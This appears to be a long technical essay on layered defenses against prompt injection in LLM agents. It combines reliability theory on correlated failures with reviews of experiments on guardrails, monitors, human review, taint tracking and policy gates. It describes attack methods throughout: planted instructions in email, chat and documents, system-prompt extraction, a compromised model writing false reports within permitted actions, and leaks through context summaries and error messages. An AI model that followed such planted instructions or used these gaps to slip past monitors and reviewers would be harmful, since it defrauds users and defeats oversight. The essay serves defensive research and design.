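Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight failed at once. Given the programs' individual failure rates, about 126 cases of joint failure would be expected if they failed independently. The difference was far too large to be chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

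Many of the shared failures came from similar misunderstandings. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer kept a limited number of digits. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults appeared in programs from different universities. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain the shared faults.

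The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Proponents of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already written in their original conclusion that the result might not extend to other programs, and that the method could still work if designers allowed for failures that occur together.

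Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that in the same data, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Multiplying the failure rates greatly overstated the benefit of redundancy.

The question has become practical again because language models can write extra versions of a program cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with producing many versions from one specification. A company might ask one model to write both its taint tracker and its payment gate. If the model misunderstands how account numbers work, both could contain the same mistake.

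### Why layers miss the same attacks

Two layers can fail together even if they share no code, administrator or designer, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed this mathematically for programs written to the same specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of input $x$, defined as the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

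$$E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is what the result would be if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and can't be negative. Two programs therefore fail independently only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with an invented example. Every program handles 99% of inputs correctly, and the other 1% vary in difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but in the example they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.58% to 64%.

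This model fits two prompt-injection detectors that read the same email better than it fits a detector and a supplier list, which do different jobs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs built by different methods. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the difficulties for methods A and B, the average chance that both programs fail is

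$$E[\theta_A\,\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini apply this equation to pairs of intrusion detection systems, where $x$ is an attack, and advise defenders to measure performance separately for each type of attack.

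For example, suppose 90% of attacks on the accounts-payable agent are crude and 10% are subtle. The company can choose between two API gates that miss the same share of attacks overall.

| Layer | Misses among crude attacks | Misses among subtle attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection layer | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Gate A, weak against the same attacks | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Gate B, strong where the injection layer is weak | 5.5% | 0.5% | 5% |

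Assume that the injection layer and the gate fail independently within each type of attack. With gate A, the chance that both miss is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.82 \times 0.41 \approx 0.034$$

With gate B it is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.055 + 0.1 \times 0.82 \times 0.005 = 0.0014$$

Gate A lets through 24 times as many attacks as gate B. Multiplying the averages gives 0.005 for both, so a test that reported only averages would miss the difference.

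If the company doubts that the layers fail independently within each type of attack, it can use Littlewood and Strigini's more cautious bound, which takes the smaller of the two miss rates for each type. The bound is 5% with gate A and 1.85% with gate B.

These calculations treat the mix of attacks as fixed, but attackers choose what to send. If they sent only subtle attacks, about 34% would pass both layers with gate A and 0.4% with gate B. A benchmark full of crude attacks could therefore make a weak combination look safe.

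With fixed rules that work as written, each layer's miss rate for a particular call is either 0 or 1. The miss rate for the inflated invoice is 1 at every layer, so it succeeds every time. It might make up a tiny share of the attacks in a test, but a dishonest supplier can choose it deliberately. Against an attacker who knows the rules, the probability form leads back to the set form, because the company has to know which harmful calls remain permitted.

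Testing the layers together avoids assuming that they fail independently, but it takes many attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the joint success rate is below one in a thousand, the company would need to run about 3,000 representative attacks with no successes. For one in a million, it would need about three million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates expected of life-critical software. Testing is even harder against an adaptive attacker, because past attacks may not represent future ones.

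### The case for relying on all the layers

Engineers disagree about how much protection comes from requiring an attack to defeat every layer. One argument for combining layers is that no single component has all the relevant facts. The framework has the taint labels, the authorization server has the delegation, and the payment service has the payment records. In the table of five payments, removing any one layer would allow at least one payment that the other two can't stop.

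Littlewood and Strigini call the best version of this approach tailored diversity. The designer finds out which threats are most likely to get past the existing layers and makes the next layer especially strong against them. Gate B in the calculation above is an example. Just building the layers separately doesn't ensure this, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed.

Overlapping layers also protect the company from its own mistakes, because no layer has to be perfect. For example, an early version of ScopeGate accepted an undefined amount, and a check elsewhere that amounts were ordinary numbers would have contained the fault.

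Defense in depth requires layers that use different evidence and are difficult to disable together. Every route to the money must also pass through them, and someone has to maintain three sets of rules. If the staff respond to false refusals by loosening all three, the company will still have three layers but will lose much of their protection.

### The case for one deterministic boundary

An O'Reilly article on agent security puts the security decision at the point of action. It mainly argues that detecting disguised instructions is an open-ended problem because attackers can always invent new disguises, whereas checking whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer. In the article's example, a procurement agent proposes to approve an invoice for $1.2 million. The policy limit is $50,000, so ordinary code rejects the call, whatever led the model to propose it.

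On this view, detectors and safer models are useful mainly because they leave fewer bad proposals for the gate to refuse and fewer alerts for staff to read. The guarantee doesn't depend on them, so there is no need to estimate how correlated the layers' failures are. If the gate reliably refuses payments above 50,000 dollars, no such payment can succeed, even if every other layer fails. Staff can also concentrate their reviews and tests on the gate, which is one short piece of code.

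The argument holds only if the agent expresses each consequential action as a structured call. If the agent wrote "please approve the Acme invoice" in prose, another language model would have to interpret the sentence, and an attacker might fool that model too. The argument also depends on the company being able to write the right rule with the facts available at the gate. The article recommends checking an amount against the company's own records instead of relying on the figure in an email. That check would catch the inflated invoice if the records included the agreed price.

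Some decisions, such as whether an email is a phishing attempt, can't be reduced to a rule. For these, the article recommends reversible actions and human review as a fallback. It also recommends narrow, temporary credentials and continued work on filtering inputs, so it doesn't call for removing the other layers.

Much of the disagreement concerns where to put the checks. A company could send the taint labels, the token and the arguments to one gate that checks them together. This gate could refuse all the payments that the three separate layers refuse in the table, but a bug in it could be a common cause of failure for every check. A single gate is easier to verify, though separate layers are more likely to stop an attack if verification misses a bug. For a rule as simple as a supplier list and a spending limit, the case for a single gate is stronger. A second check is more useful for rules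 that depend on tracing data through a language model, where mistakes are much harder to rule out.

### The case for removing a capability

The most reliable way to stop a payment is to give the agent no means of making it. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents this attack.

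The trifecta describes data theft, but the accounts-payable agent could pay the wrong person even if it had no way to send messages. Meta's Agents Rule of Two covers this case as well. According to a sponsored article in SC Media, the rule limits an agent to two of three properties: processing untrusted inputs, accessing sensitive systems, and changing state externally.

This approach is strong because a missing capability has no miss rate. An attacker can't restore the capability through repeated attempts or different wording, and the company doesn't have to estimate how this layer's failures relate to those of other layers. The forbidden action has zero probability in the probability formula and is absent from $A$ in the set form.

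The accounts-payable agent has all three properties in the Rule of Two. It reads strangers' email, uses the company's payment system, and moves money. The company could remove each in turn, at a different cost:

- **Untrusted input.** The employee selects invoices from the purchasing system, as she did for the narrower token, and the agent never opens the inbox. If someone has to copy payees and amounts into that system from emails first, the untrusted data comes in through that person.
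- **Sensitive systems.** The agent reads the emails and sorts the invoices but has no access to supplier records or the payment system. It can no longer look up the verified account for each supplier.
- **External changes.** The agent prepares the payments, and the employee releases them. A planted email can still put a false payment in front of her, so the protection depends on her checking it.

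The *SC Media* article acknowledges this trade-off. Its author, who works with agents at the security company Sophos, argues that the capabilities people most want create the danger, and that pilot programs fail when agents are too constrained to be useful. This is a practitioner's judgment in sponsored content, not a measurement, but it matches the accounts-payable case, where the agent's whole job is to read invoices and pay them.

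Removing the capability also works only if it can't return by another route. The split between a reading agent and a paying agent would satisfy the rule for each agent separately, but the two together still have all three properties if any account number can pass between them. The company has to apply the rule to the entire path from the email to the payment.

Even when an agent needs a core capability to do its job, the company can remove capabilities it doesn't need. The accounts-payable agent doesn't need to add suppliers, raise its own spending limit or forward the company's bank details. Without those tools, it can complete just as many invoices, and the remaining layers have fewer calls to check, though these would still include the call to pay the inflated invoice.

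## Experiments that add and remove layers

In an ablation, researchers switch off part of a system and repeat the same tests. For a layered defense, this shows how much protection each layer adds against the attacks in the test set. Three layers give eight combinations, from no defense to all three, and many experiments test only some of them.

The choice of combinations and attacks can change the conclusion. Suppose the company tests the accounts-payable agent with only one attack, the planted payment of 4,800 dollars to the attacker's account. The taint rule and the API check each refuse that payment, so if the company removed one layer at a time, it would measure no benefit from any layer. If it removed both the taint rule and the API check, the payment would go through. The company would measure no benefit from the token check in any combination, because the test doesn't include a payment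 on a colleague's behalf.

### A simulated model behind working monitors

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) makes the broadest of these comparisons. Its test environment has 13 tasks and 12 tools, including some that send email, edit configuration files and change the settings of industrial equipment. The attacker's instruction arrives in something the agent reads. An attack succeeds if the agent executes any action with side effects that the user's request didn't authorize. A checker judges this without consulting the defenses. The paper also rates harm by tool, from 3 for writing a file to 10 for sending confidential data out.

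The experiments covered two main kinds of defense, guardrails and monitors. Guardrails are the probabilistic controls of the injection layer: a warning in the prompt, spotlighting and a detector. Monitors are deterministic checks on proposed calls, like those in the target-API layer. The weakest monitor checks only that the tool is on a list. Stronger ones check the arguments. The strongest, the task-bound monitor, permits only the calls that the user's task needs and restricts where confidential data can go.

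Most of the results come from a simulation. The tools, monitors and checker are working code, but a formula replaces the language model. The simulated model obeys a planted instruction with probability

$$\sigma(a_0 + u + b\,s - \delta)$$

where $s$ is the strength of the attack, $u$ adjusts for the task, and $\delta$ is the reduction from the guardrails. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The researchers set $a_0$ to −1.1, $b$ to 1, and $\delta$ to 1.5 for a warning in the prompt. With these values, a model facing an attack of strength 1 on an average task obeys 48% of the time without the warning and 17% with it. These are assumptions, not measurements.

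The table shows the share of simulated attacks that led to an unauthorized action. The adaptive attacker has up to 25 attempts, and the compromised model tries every attack in the library.

| Defense | One attempt | Adaptive attacker | Compromised model | Mean harm, compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Spotlighting and detector | 7% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
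| List of permitted tools | 53% | 85% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Simple argument checks | 15% | 85% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Hardened argument checks | 15% | 31% | 62% | 2.92 |
| Task-bound monitor | 4% | 8% | 23% | 0.69 |
| Task-bound monitor, spotlighting and detector | 0% | 8% | 23% | 0.69 |

Adding guardrails to the task-bound monitor reduced the success rate of one-shot attacks from 3.9% to 0.3%, so the guardrails stopped most of the attacks that the monitor missed. As the definition of a compromised model implies, they made no difference against one, which succeeded 23.1% of the time with or without them. The guardrails also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 98% to 93%.

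The 23.1% is three of the 13 tasks. The attacks that get through misuse permitted actions, such as by writing a false statement in a report the user asked for. This is the same kind of gap as the inflated invoice. Mean harm is low because the researchers rated file writes at 3, but a false safety report at a refinery could do far more damage than that rating implies.

The result of an ablation can depend heavily on the attacker, as the two kinds of argument check show. The hardened version also catches tricks such as misleading web addresses and file paths that lead out of a permitted folder. Hardening reduces attack success from 85% to 31% when the attacker varies the arguments, but a test with only a single plain attempt would show no benefit, because both versions let through 15%.

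### Adding a human reviewer

Aljumaily and colleagues then added a simulated person who approves or refuses calls that have passed the monitor. The reviewer catches an unauthorized call with probability

$$h = 0.9 \times \max(0.3,\; 1 - 0.3L) \times 0.93^{k}$$

where $L$ is the average number of harmless requests the reviewer sees per task and $k$ counts earlier attempts and requests from the attacker. At 0.57 harmless requests per task, the reviewer catches 75% of first attempts. After ten earlier attempts or requests, this falls to 36%.

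Asking the reviewer about only the most dangerous calls added nothing, because the task-bound monitor had already refused every unauthorized call of that kind. Review helped when it was triggered by taint, meaning that once the agent had read untrusted content, the reviewer also saw less dangerous calls, including file writes. The compromised model's success rate fell from 23.1% to 8.7%, and mean harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26. The reviewer was a person with information the monitor lacked, and might notice that a report was false.

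Without a monitor, a compromised model got a severe action past the same reviewer and taint tracking in every episode. Even a reviewer who never tired and had a 90% chance of catching each bad request let severe actions through in 92.6% of episodes, because the model could keep asking. With the ordinary reviewer, limiting the model to one request per episode cut the rate of severe actions to 17.3%.

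The researchers also made the taint labels fail. With no working labels, harm behind the task-bound monitor returned to 0.69, the same as with the monitor alone. The company would lose only the benefit of taint-triggered review.

Taint-tracking failures did more harm when human review relied on the taint labels, because one fault then disabled both protections. In one variant with the hardened argument checks, the researchers saved reviewers' time by no longer sending them dangerous calls unless the session was tainted. When taint tracking then failed, the rate of severe actions rose to 7.7%, compared with 1.7% under the original rules.

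Another test removed monitor rules at random. With 80% of the rules in place, mean harm was 1.62 with the monitor alone and 0.80 with taint-triggered review. With the full set, it was 0.69 and 0.27. The extra layers therefore prevented more harm with 80% of the rules than with all of them, which supports layering for companies that doubt their rules. With no rules, however, harm was 10 in both cases.

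All the figures for human review depend on the formula above. A real employee might approve requests by habit or have no way to check whether a pressure reading in a report is correct.

### The same defenses with real models

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the 13 tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested guardrails and monitors in these runs, but not human review or taint tracking. Each defense faced 156 attacks per model, taken from a fixed set. "Proposed" is the share of runs in which the model proposed the attacker's call, and "executed" is the share in which the attacker's goal was carried out.

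| Defense | 1.5B, proposed | 1.5B, executed | 7B, proposed | 7B, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |
| Task-bound monitor, spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

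With the 7B model, attacks succeeded 8% of the time with the monitor alone and never with the layered defense. But they also never succeeded with spotlighting and the detector alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the full combination was needed to stop them.

The 12 successful attacks that make up the 8% all came from one task, in which the planted text tells the agent to write a false pressure status in a permitted report. If the 156 attacks were spread evenly across the 13 tasks, each task had 12, so the monitor stopped every attack on the other 12 tasks and none on this one. An attacker who knew this would choose that task. The detector stopped these attacks in this experiment because it checks the planted text, while the monitor checks only the agent's call, which was permitted.

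In the simulation, an adaptive attacker always beat the detector because the researchers assumed that guardrails weaken with each attempt. The real runs did not support this assumption. Based on the measured rates, an attacker making ten attempts with the best type of attack would get past spotlighting and the detector 38% of the time on the smaller model and never on the larger one. However, none of these attacks was written to fool the detector. Nasr and colleagues did aim their adaptive searches at the detectors they tested, and beat most of them.

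The formula for obedience also failed a direct test on the 1.5B model. An attack that claimed to come from the document's owner worked 50% of the time, while a supposedly stronger one posing as an urgent system notice worked 4% of the time. The simulated one-shot rates therefore deserve little weight. The compromised-model rates for the monitors don't depend on the formula, because the model always obeys in that case.

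These results depend on the policy. Aljumaily and colleagues gave the task-bound monitor the same list of authorized actions that the checker uses to judge success, and they acknowledge that this partly explains its near-perfect record on covered attacks. AID-Guard had a similar advantage in its tests.

Adding the guardrails to the task-bound monitor also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the weaker 1.5B model completed, from 71% to 44%. The 7B model completed nearly all the tasks in both cases.

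### Testing whether the failures multiply

If layers fail independently, their miss rates should multiply. Testing this requires results for each layer alone and for the layers together. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) published results for all eight combinations of layers in a three-layer defense in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*.

The researchers tested a customer-support chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Input screening checks the user's message for known attack phrases and suspicious meaning. Source tagging marks each passage as coming from the operator, the document store or the user, tells the model which to obey, and scans the retrieved documents. Output auditing checks the answer before the user sees it. The test set contained 284 attacks, and the researchers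 averaged the results over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

The miss rates need one correction before anyone multiplies them. Without a defense, 71.4% of attacks succeeded, so the models resisted the other 28.6% on their own. Each single-layer rate already includes this resistance, and multiplying the three raw rates would count it three times. The prediction should use the share of otherwise successful attacks that each layer lets through:

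$$\hat{p}_{123} = p_0 \times \frac{p_1}{p_0} \times \frac{p_2}{p_0} \times \frac{p_3}{p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate without a defense, and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the rates with one layer each. This gives

$$71.4\% \times 0.619 \times 0.725 \times 0.541 \approx 17.3\%$$

The table compares the measured rates with predictions calculated in this way.

| Layers in use | Measured attack success | Prediction if failures are independent | Harmless queries blocked or altered |
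|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | | 0.0% |
| Input screening | 44.2% | | 5.1% |
| Source tagging | 51.8% | | 1.3% |
| Output auditing | 38.6% | | 6.7% |
| Input screening and source tagging | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| Input screening and output auditing | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Source tagging and output auditing | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

The best single layer let through 38.6% of attacks, the best pair 22.4%, and all three together 11.3%. The full combination let through fewer attacks than it would if the layers failed independently, which suggests that they tended to miss different attacks. Multiplying the layers' raw rates would have predicted 8.8% and suggested instead that they tended to miss the same attacks.

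Input screening and source tagging combined performed almost exactly as predicted. Source tagging combined with output auditing did better than predicted, while input screening combined with output auditing did slightly worse. The layers in that last pair were the most likely to fail together, because both use the same small language model to represent the meaning of text, and the auditor receives the screener's warning flag. If that model misreads an unusual phrase, both checks may miss it.

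These gaps are suggestive at best. If the 284 attacks were a single random sample, a measured rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so chance alone could explain the shortfall for the third pair. The result also depends on the mix of attacks. Input screening does not check the 100 attacks hidden in documents, so a test set with more of those would give different averages and perhaps a different conclusion about independence.

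Some of the paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Ahmed and colleagues claim that the layers' combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, but the separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points and the measured combined reduction was 60.1. The combined reduction could not have exceeded that sum, because there were only 71.4 points to remove. The full system also blocked fewer harmless queries than input screening alone, even though a query counts as blocked if any layer stops or alters it. The researchers suggest that source tagging leaves fewer attacks for the auditor to deal with, but this can't explain a rate measured on harmless queries. The three sources described for the attack dataset add up to 2,240 examples, while the table showing what the dataset contains lists 2,840.

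The Qwen runs provide a much weaker test. If the guardrails and the task-bound monitor failed independently, about 0.3 of the 156 attacks on the 1.5B model would be expected to succeed, and none did. That result is equally compatible with layers that overlap considerably or complement each other perfectly. In the one-shot simulation, the same calculation gives 0.4%, compared with a measured 0.3%, but the agreement reflects how the researchers built the simulated model.

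Published data therefore do not show whether the layers are independent, even for the chatbot. The chatbot's three layers all judge text, so the result is also weak evidence about a taint rule combined with a token check.

### One filter against 15,000 attacks

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* that seems to make the other layers unnecessary. They placed three secrets, including an authentication token, in a chatbot's system prompt. In each round, an attacking model sent ten messages designed to extract the secrets, then rewrote the most successful ones for the next round. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

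Every defense that relied on the wording of the prompt eventually failed. Security rules in the prompt lasted 49 rounds, delimiters 84, an explicit ranking of instructions 247, and rules repeated at both ends of the prompt 277. Screening the user's messages failed after 39 rounds. Several of these defenses had looked strong at 25 rounds, when the repeated rules had leaked only a fragment of the instructions.

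The output filter is ordinary code that compares each reply with the text of the system prompt and blocks any reply that contains part of it. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, with the filter alone or with all the defenses combined. They ran each setup three times with 5,000 attacks per run, which should make 30,000 attacks across the two setups, so the 15,000 seems to describe only one.

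The filter's perfect score is partly due to how Deep and colleagues detected leaks. They searched replies for the same text that the filter blocks, so if the chatbot had spelled a secret backward or encoded it, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it. They acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

Their ablation also supports layering more strongly than their headline does. With only the filter removed, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst scored 0.10. Since each secret adds 0.30 to the score, none of those replies contained a secret in plain form. Each of the remaining defenses alone had eventually allowed a leak that scored 0.9 or higher. Combined, they protected the secrets for 500 rounds, and the chatbot revealed only its assigned name or phrases from its instructions. This was a single run, so it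 doesn't show that the combination would hold against a more persistent attacker.

The experiment measured leaked text, not tool calls. A filter can look for a password because the company knows the exact string. A fraudulent payment has no equivalent string, since the call itself does the damage and the agent's reply to the employee may be ordinary. The closest equivalent for the accounts-payable agent is a check against the supplier list, which is also an exact comparison.

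### Two layers on live accounts

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a combination of text screening and call authorization in more realistic conditions. The researchers installed OpenClaw, an agent that operates a user's computer and accounts, on a real server with working email, chat groups and a cryptocurrency wallet, all under their control. Their 169 attacks tried to make the agent take actions such as forwarding private email, switching off the firewall or transferring money.

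Without the added defense, between 10.7% and 29.6% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks posted in group chats succeeded every time on all five models. OpenClaw passed group messages to the model with the same role tag as its owner's requests, but tagged emails and files as tool results. A stranger in the group could therefore give instructions that looked like the owner's.

The researchers then added two layers to the agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex. A pattern matcher checks incoming text and produces warnings but doesn't block anything. A policy gate then examines each proposed tool call and its arguments, along with any warnings from the matcher and whether the session is tainted. It allows the call, blocks it, or sends it to a person for review. The rate of successful attacks fell from 27.2% to zero. On a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the gate sent eight of 899 tool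 calls for review and blocked one.

The zero depends on counting every call sent for review as stopped, which assumes that the person reviewing it would refuse it. The simulated reviewer described earlier missed a quarter of first attempts. Zhao and colleagues also wrote seven of the rules for the resources their attacks targeted, and they caution that the result isn't evidence of general protection.

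They report the zero for both layers together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The layers also aren't independent, because the gate uses the matcher's warnings. If an attack were worded to avoid the matcher's patterns, the gate would lose those warnings but would still have the arguments and its fixed rules.

### Recording which layer stopped each attack

In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) recorded all traffic between the agent and its model to determine whether each failed attack was refused by the model or blocked by the surrounding software. An overall success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. In each run, another agent with a valid login sent the target a task that hid a malicious goal. Han used three attack methods on three agent programs, each paired with five models, and repeated every combination 20 times.

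| Outcome | Runs out of 900 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the malicious part, then stopped on its own | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied fully, but the agent software blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

These counts give the conditional probabilities that the product rule needs. The model complied fully in 325 runs, or 36%. Of those 325, the agent software stopped 82 and let 243 through, a failure rate of 75%. So

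$$0.361 \times 0.748 \approx 0.27$$

The agent software could act only on attacks that got past the model. It stopped a quarter of those, or 9% of all attacks. These figures can't show whether the two layers fail independently, because that would require knowing how often the software would have blocked the attacks that the model refused. In those runs, there was no complete attack for it to block.

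The three agent programs differed in where they stopped attacks.

| Agent program | Model refused | Stopped later | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| OpenClaw | 35% | 41% | 24% |
| Claude Code | 46% | 9% | 45% |

All three programs used the same five models, so the difference in refusals must come from how the programs handled the incoming task. Hermes adds a warning that the sender is untrusted. OpenClaw adds only a note that the message came from another agent, and Claude Code adds nothing, because it has no built-in support for such messages. Han tested such labels separately for messages, tools and memory, and concluded that marking untrusted content makes models markedly better at recognizing attacks.

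OpenClaw's models refused attacks less often than Claude Code's, but fewer attacks succeeded because far more of them stopped partway. The success rate alone doesn't show this difference. A company that wanted to improve OpenClaw would probably start with its labels, while the Claude Code setup also had little protection after the model began to comply.

Han designed the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, not to imitate real attackers, so the 27% isn't an estimate of real-world risk. Another model classified the outcomes, and a person resolved cases where its two judgments differed.

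### Why the results seem to disagree

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that layering is necessary. Deep and colleagues conclude that one filter outperformed everything else, and Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that guardrails don't change the worst case. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they tested.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Attacker | What counts as success |
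|---|---|---|---|
| Aljumaily and colleagues, simulation | Guardrails, monitor, taint-triggered review | One-shot, adaptive, compromised model | An unauthorized action |
| Aljumaily and colleagues, real models | Guardrails, monitor | Fixed attacks | The attacker's intended action |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Input screening, source tagging, output auditing | Fixed attacks | A reply that serves the attacker's goal |
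| Deep and colleagues | Prompt rules, input screening, output filter | Adaptive, up to 500 rounds | Any system-prompt text in the reply |
| Zhao and colleagues | Both layers on or off | Fixed attacks | The attacker's intended action |
| Han | Agent program, model, attack method | Fixed attacks | Sensitive data taken from the machine |

How valuable the guardrails appear depends largely on the attacker. Spotlighting and a detector reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on the 7B model from 86% to zero. When the model is assumed to be compromised, the guardrails are also assumed to contribute nothing. The first result is more relevant to a company that expects mostly copied attack emails, but the company still needs the second to know what a determined attacker could do.

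The outcome being measured determines whether an exact rule is possible. Deep and colleagues counted text that the company could list in advance, so a simple comparison could catch it. Many of the chatbot attacks aimed to change the chatbot's behavior, for example by making it adopt a different persona, and such a change has no exact definition. No single layer could be guaranteed to stop these attacks, so each additional imperfect layer helped.

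Adding a layer sometimes changes nothing, depending on its type. Human review of the most severe calls had no effect behind a monitor that already refused them, while taint-triggered review added a judgment about content that the monitor couldn't make. Two layers that examine the same evidence may still catch each other's mistakes, as the combined prompt defenses did in the 5,000 attacks without a filter, but only if they make different mistakes.

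None of these experiments varies taint, identity and API controls together. The simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues comes closest, combining a monitor at the call with taint tracking that triggers review, but it has no identity layer. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a system that also lacks a control on the agent's identity but combines the other two. The system records which actions untrusted content suggested and separately checks whether the user authorized each call. Attack success was at most 0.63% in its four main test settings. Han deliberately left out permissions that depend on the caller, because an attack blocked by permissions would never have reached the model or the agent software whose defenses the experiment compared.

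A test of all three layers would need to cover the eight on/off combinations and include attacks that only the identity layer can stop, such as a payment on a colleague's behalf or a call from an agent with no authority to pay. It would also need to submit the attacker's calls directly, as Tong and colleagues did with AID-Guard. If the model filters the attacks first, the later layers are tested only on those that get past it, and the results don't show whether those layers would have caught the rest.

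## Faults that defeat several layers at once

A company can look for common causes that would defeat several of its taint, identity and API controls at once, even without a joint test of them.

Layers fail together when they depend on the same text, model, key or person. The company can therefore check that the layers have separate inputs, decision logic, keys, policy authors and administrators. It can also check that all layers act on the same interpretation of each call, and that no layer relies on another's decision instead of making its own.

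Some of the experiments below give the attacker a signing key or control of a gateway, whereas the usual threat model assumes an outsider who can only plant content. They show what each layer contributes after another has failed.

### Separate inputs

A policy derived from the user's request protects a payment only if the attacker can't write part of that request. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that long sessions can break this condition. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the agent software compacts it by asking a model to summarize the earlier turns, then continues from the summary. In all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted this summary as a user message. An authorizer that reads the latest user message would treat a summary of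 everything in the session, including an attacker's email, as the user's words.

The researchers tested this with Progent, configured to write a new policy for each request. The agent completed 68% of later tasks with this setup, but only 12% with a single policy per session. In one test, the user had named the payee for a rent payment, and a planted notice gave the attacker's account instead. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed a payment to that account, while policies based on the summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another.

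A better summary can't fully solve the problem. Let $p_L$ be the chance that an authorizer accepts a value from a legitimate record and $p_A$ the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's record. If the authorizer sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote it, then

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

where the right-hand side is the total variation distance between what the system reads in the two cases. If the forged notice looks exactly like a real one, the distance is zero and the authorizer must treat them alike.

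To fix this, Fei and colleagues attach a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. The agent still reads the summary, but the authorizer receives only the tagged messages, unchanged and in order. If one is missing or altered, the authorizer permits nothing. In tests, no attacker action succeeded in any of the 40 sessions under attack. An attacker who could tamper with the stored messages could still block the agent's work.

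Separate inputs have the same drawback as IntentCap's leases when the user leaves the details to a document. *PlanGuard* (2026) checks an agent's calls against a plan made without outside content, so it can confirm that a user wants to pay a bill that arrived by email, but not who should receive the money.

If the company lets the email that steers the agent also shape the rule that should stop the agent, the injection layer and the target-API layer fail together.

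### Leaks into an isolated planner

CaMeL's runtime treats whatever its isolated planner writes as trusted, so if an attacker's text reaches the planner, both the isolation and the taint labels fail.

*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defenses, mostly with GPT-4o, and studied the attacks that got through. In one CaMeL failure, the planner's program crashed on untrusted text. The error message sent back to the planner for debugging quoted that text, and the planner followed the instruction in the quote. The paper also demonstrated a similar leak in IsolateGPT, which separates a central planning model from the models that carry out each step.

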